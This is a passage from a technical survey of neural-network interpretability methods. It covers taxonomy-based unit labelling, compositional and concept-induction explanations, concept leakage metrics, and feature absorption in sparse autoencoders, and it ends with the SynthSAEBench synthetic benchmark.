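Suppose a dataset has labels for "dog" and "cat" but not "animal". Dogs and cats cover 100 positions each, and a unit fires at 60 dog positions, 60 cat positions and 30 others. Its IoU is 0.32 for "dog", 0.32 for "cat" and 0.52 for "animal", so "animal" describes the unit best. Massidda and Bacciu linked the object labels of the Broden collection to WordNet, which expanded 672 labels to 1,177 concepts. In AlexNet, an early image network, more than half of the concepts that IoU matched to a unit were ones added from WordNet.

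An inferred mask for a concept covers only the objects that people labelled with narrower concepts in the taxonomy. If dogs and cats are the only labelled animals, "animal" has the same mask as "carnivore", and "canine" has the same mask as "dog", so no score can distinguish the two concepts in either pair. A unit that responds to all animals may score worse on "animal" than one that responds to all animals except birds, because each response to an unlabelled bird counts as an error.

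### How the choice of score changes the answer

Many units respond to several unrelated concepts. IoU penalises such a unit on each of them, because firing on one concept counts as an error for the others. Massidda and Bacciu therefore also use recall, the share of a concept's positions at which the unit fires. They applied both scores to unit 196 in the last block of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes.

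| Rank | By IoU | By recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | House, 0.098 | Bandstand, 0.631 |
| 2 | Shelter, 0.035 | Pavilion, 0.568 |
| 3 | Building, 0.031 | Shed, 0.469 |
| 4 | Roof, 0.025 | Greenhouse, 0.403 |
| 5 | Hovel, 0.021 | Circus tent, 0.401 |

The two lists have no concept in common. Recall favours specific concepts. If the children's masks do not overlap, a parent's recall is the average of its children's recalls, weighted by their size, so it cannot exceed the best child's recall. Precision favours general concepts, because a parent's mask contains every hit on any of its children.

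Recall alone would give a unit that fired everywhere a score of 1 on every concept. Massidda and Bacciu prevent this by choosing $\beta$ for each unit so that the unit fires at 0.5% of positions, as in Network Dissection. A unit whose firing was unrelated to a concept would then have an expected recall of 0.005. The score for "bandstand" is 126 times as high. Because the firing rate is fixed, recall is proportional to the ratio of the observed overlap to the overlap expected by chance.

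However, the threshold does not stop very rare concepts from ranking first. "Bandstand" is not among the five best concepts by IoU, so its IoU is at most about 0.021. Combined with a recall of 0.631, this implies that bandstands account for at most about 2% of the unit's firing. It also implies that they cover too little of the pictures for any unit with this firing rate to reach an IoU of 0.04 for them, the level at which Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector. It would therefore be wrong to call the unit a bandstand detector, even though it responds to most bandstand positions.

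Trained directions learn their own $\beta$, so their firing rate is not fixed and they could easily achieve high recall by firing often. Massidda and Bacciu score them with F1, which also penalises false positives.

### Linking units into circuits

Massidda and Bacciu then use the taxonomy to group units across layers. They keep every direction-concept pair whose score exceeds a threshold, and link two pairs if one direction comes before the other in the network and the two concepts are similar enough. The similarity measure, by Jiang and Conrath, combines the concepts' places in WordNet with word frequencies in text. Any set of pairs connected by these links is a circuit. If the similarity threshold is too low, everything merges into one circuit, and if it is too high, few links remain.

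The method links only related concepts, so its circuits will have a common theme even if the network doesn't use their units together. Testing whether it does requires an intervention. One circuit in AlexNet contained 27 units that matched six concepts, including "garment", "shirt" and "sweater". Massidda and Bacciu removed these units and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct scene is among the network's five best guesses, for each of 365 scene classes. Accuracy fell by 8 percentage points for clothing stores, 6 for gift shops and 5 for dressing rooms, and few other classes changed much. Removing other circuits also reduced accuracy mainly on a few classes related to the circuit's concepts.

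As a control, they removed only the units that matched "jersey", the most common concept in the clothing circuit. Accuracy on clothing stores fell by 5 points, and the five most affected classes now included hardware stores and castles. But this control removes fewer units, so we would expect a smaller drop anyway. Removing 27 random units from the same layers would have been a better comparison. The experiment shows that the clothing units matter for scenes that contain clothes, but not that information flows along the links between them.

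Massidda and Bacciu adapted TCAV to measure influence along the links. The weight of a link is the share of a concept's positions at which a small step along the earlier direction raises the value along the later one, minus 0.5. In ResNet-18, the weight from "vertebrate" to "placental mammal" was 0.368, which corresponds to about 87% of positions. Links between randomly chosen concepts averaged zero. This result is weaker evidence of a hierarchy than it looks, because most labelled vertebrates in such pictures are probably placental mammals, and two directions trained on nearly the same regions would influence each other even if the network had no hierarchy of animals.

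### Logical formulas over labels

The union of "dog" and "cat" is an OR of two labels that has a name. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, also allow combinations without names. They build formulas from labels with AND, OR and NOT, and search for the one that has the highest IoU with a unit. For example, Network Dissection labels unit 106 of a ResNet-18 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten labels reaches 0.17 and includes tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts but excludes football fields, so the unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general.

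Across the layer's 512 units, formulas of up to ten labels raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Some increase was expected, because the search can always return a shorter formula. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while the others fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

A unit that closely matches a human concept may not help the network. In the image network, predictions were more accurate when units with a high IoU were active (a correlation of 0.31). In a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The units best described by formulas in that network responded to shallow cues, such as high word overlap between the two sentences.

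There are so many possible formulas that Mu and Andreas kept only the ten best partial formulas at each step, a procedure called beam search. Beam search can miss the best formula if that formula's parts score poorly on their own. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed an algorithm that always finds the best formula under the usual restrictions on its form. They found that 10–40% of beam-search explanations were suboptimal when concepts overlapped. This matters for taxonomies because every parent concept overlaps with all of its children.

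### Concept induction

Formulas over a few hundred labels can only describe a unit in those terms. Concept induction searches a much larger knowledge base. It starts from examples that activate a unit strongly and examples that do not, and looks for a logical description that fits the former and excludes the latter. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, applied it to the 64 units of a late layer in a scene classifier, with a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. They connected each picture to the hierarchy through the objects that people had labelled in it, without using the objects' positions. If $P$ is the set of positive examples and $N$ the set of negative ones, the score of a description $E$ is

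$$\mathrm{coverage}(E)=\frac{|\{p\in P: E \text{ holds for } p\}|+|\{n\in N: E \text{ does not hold for } n\}|}{|P\cup N|}$$

This is plain accuracy, which can be high even for a description that fits nothing. Testing each description on new pictures therefore makes sense, and Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) did this in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*. They repeated the method on SUN2012, another collection of scenes. Pictures counted as positive if they brought a unit to at least 80% of its maximum activation and as negative if they brought it to 20% or less, and the method ignored the rest. They then retrieved web images for each description and accepted the description if at least 80% of the images activated the unit.

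By this standard, 32 of 64 units had a confirmed description, compared with 19 in the earlier study. But the standard measures only recall, so a unit can pass however often it fires for other things. One "skyscraper" unit fired on every skyscraper picture but also on about 67% of pictures retrieved for other descriptions. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) make the same criticism in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, arguing that labelling a unit also requires testing its precision.

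Sen Sarma and colleagues found that 29 of the 32 units responded significantly more strongly to pictures of the described concept than to other pictures. One of the three exceptions was a "field" unit with a coverage of 0.976, so high coverage evidently doesn't guarantee a significantly stronger response to the concept. Some of the successes are also less informative than they seem, because six of the confirmed units were described as "snowy mountain", one of the ten scenes the network was trained to recognise.

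Researchers have since extended concept induction beyond object labels. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) uses acoustic tags to describe units in classifiers of musical genres and instruments. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) replaces object labels with measured properties of image patches and applies the method at three depths of a network.

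### Categories that the taxonomy lacks

When an explanation doesn't match a reference label, the two may really disagree, or one may just be more general than the other. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used WordNet to separate these cases. They computed formulas for the same units twice, once with regions marked by people and once with regions that a segmentation model drew for a list of words. For the strongest activations, the two sets of formulas shared only 56% of their labels. One unit, for example, was labeled "CD player" using the human regions and "video player" using the model's.

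La Rosa and Gilpin searched WordNet for a common ancestor of each mismatched pair, replaced both labels with it, and repeated the comparison until they found no more. This reduced 150 concepts to 101 but explained few of the mismatches:

| Relation between the mismatched labels | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| They have a meaningful common ancestor in WordNet | 4% |
| They appear together in more than 75% of the relevant pictures, as "traffic light" and "road" do | 8% |
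| They appear together in more than 50% | 17% |
| They appear together less often or never | 19% |

Any two nouns in WordNet share an ancestor, so La Rosa and Gilpin had to decide which ancestors were too general to count. They excluded about 40, including "container" and "piece of furniture". "Cushion" and "pillow" still remained separate, which they attribute to gaps in WordNet. The taxonomy provides possible levels of description, but people have to choose the level at which two labels count as the same.

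A network may also have categories that no level of the taxonomy contains. Mu and Andreas found a unit whose best short formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". It appears from the pictures to detect vertical rails, for which the data had no label. WordNet could not have supplied one, because it groups objects by what they are, and cradles and buses are alike only in how they look. Of the 88 units that Mu and Andreas considered meaningful, 28 responded to a recognisable visual pattern but had formulas made up of seemingly unrelated words. Giunchiglia, Bagchi and Diao (2022) describe the general problem as a mismatch between the concepts people form through vision and those they form through language.

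The opposite error is to report human categories that the network does not use. La Rosa and Gilpin tested a bird species classifier on general scenes and found a unit with an IoU of 0.328 for "pool table", eight times Network Dissection's threshold for a detector. The bird pictures contain no pool tables. The unit presumably responds to some shape or colour that it normally uses for birds, and "pool table" was the closest label available.

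A low score is therefore ambiguous, because the unit may have no clear concept or one that the vocabulary lacks. A high score for "animal" shows that the unit's firing overlaps with regions labelled as animals, but not that the network groups dogs with cats because both are animals. It might group them because both have fur. The relations inside a network can also differ from those in any reasonable taxonomy. Lee and colleagues mention a network in which "apron" was similar to "female", which reflects a bias the network learned. WordNet contains no such link, so a test based on WordNet's relations would not cover it.

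## Measurements of the relations between learned concepts

Scoring each concept separately cannot show whether a model has learned the correct relations between concepts. For example, a bird classifier may label both "grey wings" and "grey tail" correctly on nearly every picture using only the wings, as long as the two colours go together in the test pictures as they did in training. Researchers therefore measure relations directly, by comparing the representations of different concepts or by testing the model on combinations that were rare in training.

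### Which concepts lie close together

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, take one vector per concept from a trained model and look at which concepts are neighbours. "Yellow head" should be closer to "yellow neck" than to "green tail". Let $N(v_i)$ be the $t$ nearest neighbours of concept $i$ in one set of vectors, and $N(v'_i)$ its neighbours in another set. With $k$ concepts, the distance between the two sets is

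$$\delta=1-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{|N(v_i)\cap N(v'_i)|}{t}$$

Three of their scores have the form $1-\delta$. Stability compares two training runs with different random seeds. Robustness compares a normal run with one in which the pictures contain noise and 1% of the concept labels are flipped. Faithfulness compares the model's vectors with vectors that record how much each concept changes the prediction of each class.

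As a reference, Raman and colleagues use the labels themselves. The vector for a concept is then a list of ones and zeros showing which training pictures contain it, so neighbours are concepts that often occur together. They compared this reference with CAVs, with vectors trained on label co-occurrence (Concept2Vec), and with concept embedding models (CEMs), a variant of the CBM that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. On the bird pictures, with 112 concepts and $t=3$, the scores were:

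| Source of the vectors | Faithfulness | Robustness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAVs | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| CEM | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Concept2Vec | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Labels | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

After retraining, the three neighbours of a CAV or a CEM vector agreed with the old ones no better than chance, since two random choices of three neighbours from 111 concepts overlap by 3/111, or 0.027, on average. On chest x-rays with 13 concepts, chance is 0.25, and stability was 0.26 for CAVs and 0.44 for the CEM. Even on coloured digits, where every digit had its own colour, the CEM matched only 87% of concepts with their partner.

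These scores show that distances between CAVs can't be used to determine how a network relates its concepts, but the networks may still contain the relations. The CAV that best separates grey wings from everything else may leave out whatever grey wings share with grey tails. The reference also has an unfair advantage in stability, since computing it involves no training.

Relations can also improve interventions. If a person confirms that a bird has grey wings, a model could infer the tail colour. Raman and colleagues replaced each unconfirmed concept with the average value of its nearest confirmed neighbours. With neighbours taken from the labels, accuracy on the bird pictures rose when people had confirmed between 20% and 80% of the concept groups. A model trained for 50 rounds with these replacements did better than one trained for 100 rounds without them. Accuracy fell by up to 10% when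 the neighbours came from CAVs or the CEM. The gain came from relations in the training labels, so it does not show that any model had learned them.

### Concepts that usually occur together

A strong correlation between two concepts in the training data can prevent a model from learning one of them. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, erased the bill from a picture of a bird and found that a concept model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. To detect such failures without editing pictures, they split the test set for each pair of concepts into dependent samples, which contain both concepts or neither, and independent samples, which contain exactly one. On the bird data, accuracy on independent samples was lower for more strongly correlated pairs.

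Heidemann and colleagues then rendered pictures of simple 3D shapes so that they could control the correlation. In one data set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) always appeared together. On test pictures without this correlation, the model recognised the torus with 99.5% accuracy and the icosphere with 43.1%, about what it would score by reporting an icosphere whenever it detected a torus. No method could do better from these labels alone, because the labels fit "torus" and "icosphere" equally well.

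The failure also occurred at correlations below 1, where the labels do distinguish the concepts. If each shape appears in half the pictures, a correlation of 0.94 leaves only 3% of pictures with exactly one of the two shapes. Icosphere accuracy in that setting was 71.9%, and giving the independent samples 14 times the weight in training raised it to 80.6%. An ordinary test set, with the same correlation as the training data, did not reveal the problem.

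A correlation between two concepts can even reduce accuracy on a third. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy fell to 44.0% for cubes and to 77.2% for cylinders, although cylinders were not correlated with either shape. Training a separate network for each concept restored accuracy to about 98% for cylinders but did not improve it for cubes. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that cubes and cylinders share visual features, and that the joint network did not learn these features because it could infer cubes from tori.

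### Leakage and impurity

Information about one concept may leak into the learned version of another. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. A tumour's grade describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage describes how far it has spread. The two are correlated, so a learned "grade" may also carry information about stage. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unintentionally change the information about stage that the label predictor receives.

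*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as surplus accuracy, the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. A surplus proves that extra information reaches the label, but the lack of one is weak evidence against leakage if the true concepts already suffice for the task. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on pictures of 3D shapes, and both predicted every concept and every label with an accuracy of 1.000, so neither could show a surplus. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model's accuracy stayed perfect and the other's fell by 67 percentage points.

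Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, ask whether a learned concept predicts the other concepts better than the true concept does. For every pair, they train a small network to predict the true concept $j$ from the learned concept $\hat c_i$. They record its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it, in a matrix $\pi(\hat c,c)$. A second matrix $\pi(c,c)$ uses the true concepts as inputs. The oracle impurity score is the difference between the two, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

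$$\mathrm{OIS}=\frac{2}{k}\,\|\pi(\hat c,c)-\pi(c,c)\|_F$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Ordinary correlations do not count as impurity, because they appear in both matrices. However, squaring removes the sign, so a concept raises the score whether it predicts too little or too much.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the OIS on concept values with and without hidden information. They drew five weakly correlated concepts and represented each as a number between 0.95 and 1 if present and between 0 and 0.05 if absent. In the pure version, the position within the range was random. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 slices and used the choice of slice to encode the other four concepts. Rounding gives perfect concept accuracy in both versions. The OIS rose from 0.047 in the pure version to 0.226 in the impure version, while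 several established measures of disentanglement hardly changed.

The increase is still far too small. Every number in the impure version determines all five concepts, so a perfect decoder would achieve an AUC of 1 for every pair. The true concepts predict one another with an AUC of about 0.58, so the correct OIS is about 0.75. The small networks evidently missed most of the hidden information, so a low OIS may result from a weak decoder.

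Parisini and colleagues replace the trained networks with estimates of mutual information. The mutual information $I(a,b)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$, and the entropy $H(b)$ is the uncertainty to begin with. They define concepts-task leakage (CTL), which concerns the label $y$, and interconcept leakage (ICL), which concerns the other concepts:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\!\left(0,\frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

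$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\max\!\left(0,\frac{I(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)}{\sqrt{H(\hat c_i)H(\hat c_j)}}-\frac{I(c_i,c_j)}{\sqrt{H(c_i)H(c_j)}}\right)$$

Suppose three independent concepts are each present half the time, and the label is 1 if at least two are present. Knowing one true concept removes about 19% of the uncertainty about the label. A learned concept that determined the label would remove 100%, so its CTL would be 0.81.

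CBMs that pass only rounded concept values to a separately trained label predictor have no leakage by construction. CTL and ICL were close to zero for such models, but the OIS was not. Parisini and colleagues also measured how much accuracy models lost when they received the true concepts. Across six data sets, this loss had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.84 with CTL, always higher than with the OIS. Its correlation with ICL was higher than with the OIS on only three of the six, so the evidence for CTL is stronger than for ICL.

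Leakage often arises because the named concepts are not enough to solve the task. Leakage increased in eight of nine settings when Parisini and colleagues removed about a third of the concepts, and in seven of nine when the label depended on combinations of concepts that a linear predictor could not express. CEMs leaked at every setting, and putting more weight on the concept labels made their vectors carry more information about other concepts, even in data where the concepts were almost unrelated. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that some models deliberately include a route around the bottleneck, and that removing it can greatly reduce accuracy.

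A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary CBM had a CTL of 0.052 and an energy-based variant had a CTL of only 0.002, but the variant predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. *CBM-Bench* (2026) combines CTL with a purity score, which compares how well the best and second-best learned concepts match each true concept. But the gap between these two matches will be small, even in a perfect model, when two true concepts nearly always occur together.

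*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a simpler test, which shuffles the concept labels between training examples and retrains the model. The shuffled labels keep their relations to one another but no longer describe the pictures, so accuracy should fall to chance if predictions depend on what the concepts mean. The paper's own model, which represents dependencies between concepts, passed, whereas a label-free CBM leaked strongly. Building relations into a model therefore does not necessarily cause leakage.

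### Absorption

Any hierarchy in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has to come from the activations and the training loss, and the loss can favour the wrong one. Suppose an animal that is not a dog has the activation $p$, and a dog has $p+c$, where $p$ stands for "animal", $c$ for what is specific to dogs, and the two directions have length one and are at right angles. Two dictionaries rebuild both activations perfectly:

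| Dictionary | Active on other animals | Active on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| $\{p,\ c\}$ | $p$ | $p$ and $c$ |
| $\{p,\ p+c\}$ | $p$ | $p+c$ |

If 5% of inputs show dogs and 20% show other animals, the first dictionary uses 0.30 latents per input on average and the second uses 0.25. Sparsity therefore favours the second, in which the "animal" latent does not fire on dogs, an effect called absorption.

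Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that an SAE can move gradually from one solution to the other. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The "animal" latent reads along $p-\delta c$ and writes $p$, and the "dog" latent reads along $c$ and writes $c+\delta p$. On a dog, the latents have the values $1-\delta$ and 1, so the reconstruction is

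$$(1-\delta)\,p+(c+\delta p)=p+c$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but as $\delta$ increases, the sum of the latents, which the sparsity penalty measures, falls from 2 to 1. In the proof, the written direction also grows longer as $\delta$ increases. Most SAEs fix its length at one, which makes the "dog" latent larger, but the sum still falls steadily, from 2 to about 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues found the predicted pattern in trained toy SAEs. Four independent features each got their own latent, but when one feature occurred only with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing on inputs containing both. The effect was weaker but still visible when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time.

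Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model using spelling, where the correct hierarchy is known. The word "short" always starts with S, so a latent for "starts with S" should fire on it. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the best such latent had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead, and its direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction found by a probe. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

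The spelling result suggests that the first dictionary is correct, because the model relied on the same S direction for "short" that the probe had found across many words. The second dictionary would be correct if $p+c$ were simply the network's own direction for dogs.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed if the probe correctly classifies its first letter, all the main latents for that letter are inactive, and a single other latent that contains the letter's direction has by far the largest effect on the answer. These conditions exclude partial absorption, so the rate is probably an underestimate. The metric also doesn't work after layer 17, because the model has already copied the letter information to a later position in the text. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested,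 including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

### Hedging and nested dictionaries

Making the dictionary smaller does not solve the problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes related features together. Suppose 10% of inputs are dogs, 30% are other animals, and the SAE has only one latent. If its direction is exactly $p$, the reconstruction misses $c$ on every dog, for an average squared error of 0.10. The error is lowest, at about 0.07, when the "animal" latent tilts toward dogs, to about $p+0.3c$, even though this makes the reconstruction of other animals slightly wrong. This hedging comes from the reconstruction term and needs only a correlation, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity term and needs a hierarchy or something close to one.

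To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that a new latent now represented, the old latent's direction should change along the new latent's direction. They subtracted the change along random directions and compared the result with that of an SAE trained for equally long without added latents. Hedging was much stronger in narrow SAEs, but even SAEs with 65,536 latents had some.

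Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to keep general and specific latents in one dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, require the first few latents to rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal M$ the list of group sizes, the main part of the loss is

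$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\|a-\hat a_m\|^2$$

In the dog example, suppose the first group contains "animal" but not "dog". If the "animal" latent does not fire on dogs, the first group reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If it fires, only $c$ is missing and the error is 1. Absorption now increases the first group's error by 1, so it lowers the total loss only if the sparsity gain is larger than this increase.

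A Matryoshka SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested groups and 40 active on average, had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE of the same size. It used one latent on average to represent the first letter of a word, while the standard SAE used three. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the standard SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. Matryoshka SAEs also recover hierarchies in synthetic data, where the true features are known.

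However, the small inner groups are narrow SAEs, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues improved the latents by adjusting each group's weight in the loss, but neither problem disappeared. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same features in different training runs. The order of the groups is also not a taxonomy. A latent comes early because it helps reconstruct many inputs, and the loss does not specify that "dog" belongs under "animal" rather than "vehicle".

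*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead changes the encoder to use matching pursuit, an older technique. It selects the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts the activation's component along that direction, and repeats the search on the remainder. Each choice therefore depends on the earlier ones, whereas a standard SAE computes all its latents at once.

### The geometry of a hierarchy

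The dog example assumed that "animal" and the part specific to dogs are at right angles. Park and colleagues argue that language models really do arrange hierarchies this way in the unembedding layer, which turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). With suitably transformed coordinates, their condition for a concept and its parent is

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{dog}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0$$

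Substituting $p$ for "animal" and $p+c$ for "dog" gives $p\cdot c=0$, the assumption in the example.

A right angle is weaker evidence than it seems if the parent vector is the average of its members' vectors. Let $m$ be the average of $n$ unit vectors that are all at right angles to each other. The dot product of $m$ with any of them is $1/n$, and so is the dot product of $m$ with itself, so the difference between any member and $m$ is exactly at right angles to $m$. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are already nearly at right angles to each other, so an arbitrary list of words would almost pass the test. The test is convincing only if real categories do better than arbitrary ones.

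*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the geometry to how often words appear together in text. If this explanation is right, the geometry is more like the label vectors of Raman and colleagues than a stored taxonomy, and finding it does not show that a model uses the fact that dogs are animals.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) moves the test into the layers where the model processes its input. Park and colleagues could study only single-token concepts, which excludes cases such as "Babe Ruth is a baseball player". The newer method fits a linear map from the representation of the specific concept in an earlier layer to that of its parent in a later one. The paper treats recovering and steering the parent separately from the geometry, and sets a stricter causal test for the whole hierarchy,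 in which an edit to one relation should be consistent with the others. If an edit turned Babe Ruth from a baseball player into a city, for example, the model should also stop treating him as a person.

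## Artificial activations built from known features

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to test for absorption because its hierarchy is certain, but they still needed a probe to estimate the direction for "starts with S". Artificial activations remove the need for this estimate because researchers choose the feature directions themselves. They add the directions up to form activations and train an SAE on the sums alone. They can then compare each latent with the true directions.

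The approach goes back to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, who generated sparse features artificially so that they knew what a tiny network had to store. The network still learned its own directions for those features during training. Later experiments on SAEs often fixed the directions as well, but many used fewer than ten independent features, and designs varied between papers. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scaled the approach up to thousands of features with hierarchy, correlation and superposition. It also provided a standard configuration so that researchers can compare SAEs on the same data.

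### How the generator builds an activation

The standard configuration has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature's direction $d_i$ starts as a random unit vector, and a short optimisation then pushes the directions apart. Some overlap is unavoidable with 21 features per dimension. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.

The hierarchy consists of 128 trees. Each root has four children, each child has four of its own, and these have four more, so a tree contains 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features. The trees hold 10,880 features in total, and the other 5,504 have no parents or children. The generator produces an activation in five steps:

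1. **Correlated firing.** It draws a number $g_i$ for every feature from a normal distribution, and the feature fires if the number exceeds a threshold. A feature that should fire on 10% of inputs has a threshold of 1.28, because 10% of a standard normal distribution lies above that value. To create correlations, each $g_i$ mixes 25 random numbers that all features share with noise of its own.
2. **Parent-child rule.** A child stays active only if its parent is active.
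3. **Sibling exclusion.** If several children of one parent would fire, a random one stays active and the others are set to zero.
4. **Magnitudes.** Each active feature gets a strength $c_i$, with an average between 4 and 5. A child's strength also scales with its parent's.
5. **Summation.** The activation is the sum of the active directions, weighted by their strengths, plus a constant vector $b$.

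Without the hierarchy, the steps reduce to

$$z_i=\begin{cases}1 & g_i>\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad c_i=z_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i+\sigma_i\varepsilon_i),\qquad a=\sum_i c_i d_i+b$$

Here $p_i$ is the feature's firing rate, $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a threshold, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise.

Suppose "animal", "dog" and "bird" all exceed their thresholds, and the exclusion rule keeps "dog" and drops "bird". If "animal" has a strength of 6 and an average strength of 5, the generator multiplies the strength of "dog" by 6/5, raising it from 4.5 to 5.4, for example. The two features then contribute $6\,d_{\text{animal}}+5.4\,d_{\text{dog}}$ to the activation.

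The second and third steps would make children too rare, so the generator samples them more often at the start. If "animal" fires on 20% of inputs and "dog" should fire on 5%, "dog" has to pass its threshold 25% of the time. A further factor approximately compensates for the siblings that are not selected.

Firing rates follow a power law from 40% down to 0.05%, and an average of 34 features are active per input. With the standard settings, the first step typically gives the numbers $g_i$ of two features a correlation of only about 0.05, far below the 0.94 at which the concept models of Heidemann and colleagues failed. Most of the dependence between features therefore comes from the trees.

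### Scores for a recovered dictionary

To score an SAE with $L$ latents against $N$ true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare each latent's direction $w_j$ with each true direction $d_i$. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents and features one to one, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}}|w_j\cdot d_i|$$

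Uniqueness asks whether different latents represent different features. It is the number of distinct features that are the closest match of some latent, divided by the number of latents. Suppose two latents have the following cosine similarities with two features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Latent 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Pairing latent 1 with feature 1 and latent 2 with feature 2 gives a total similarity of 1.0. The other pairing gives a higher total, 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, so the MCC is 1.1/2 = 0.55. Uniqueness is 0.5 because both latents are most similar to the first feature. Averaging each latent's similarity to its closest feature, without one-to-one pairing, would give 0.85 even though the dictionary almost entirely misses the second feature.

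A third score measures whether latents fire at the right times. It is the average F1 of the latents, with each latent treated as a detector for the feature closest to it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The MCC then averages over 4,096 pairs and does not directly penalise the SAE for missing the other 12,288 features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) treats the 4,096 most frequent features as the ones an SAE of this size could recover. An SAE with exactly these features' directions and the correct codes would score 1 on both MCC and F1.

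### Recovery and reconstruction come apart

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million activations each, with an average of 15 to 45 latents active. The SAEs differ mainly in the rule that determines which latents are active.

| Architecture | Which latents are active | Reconstruction | Recovery (F1 and MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Those that remain above zero under a penalty on their sum | Poor | Poor |
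| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold | Middling | Middling |
| BatchTopK | The largest across a batch of inputs, up to a fixed average number | Middling | Middling |
| Matryoshka | As in BatchTopK, but nested groups must each rebuild the activation | Poor | Best |
| Matching Pursuit | The best match to what remains, one at a time | Best | Poor |

The best Matryoshka SAE had an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained with the true labels for the 4,096 most frequent features, averaged 0.974, so the activations contain information that the SAEs did not extract. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tuned each probe's firing threshold to maximise its F1, whereas they counted an SAE latent as firing whenever its value was above zero. Some of the gap may therefore come from weak false firings rather than wrong directions. Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered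 precision, and no setting brought F1 close to 1.

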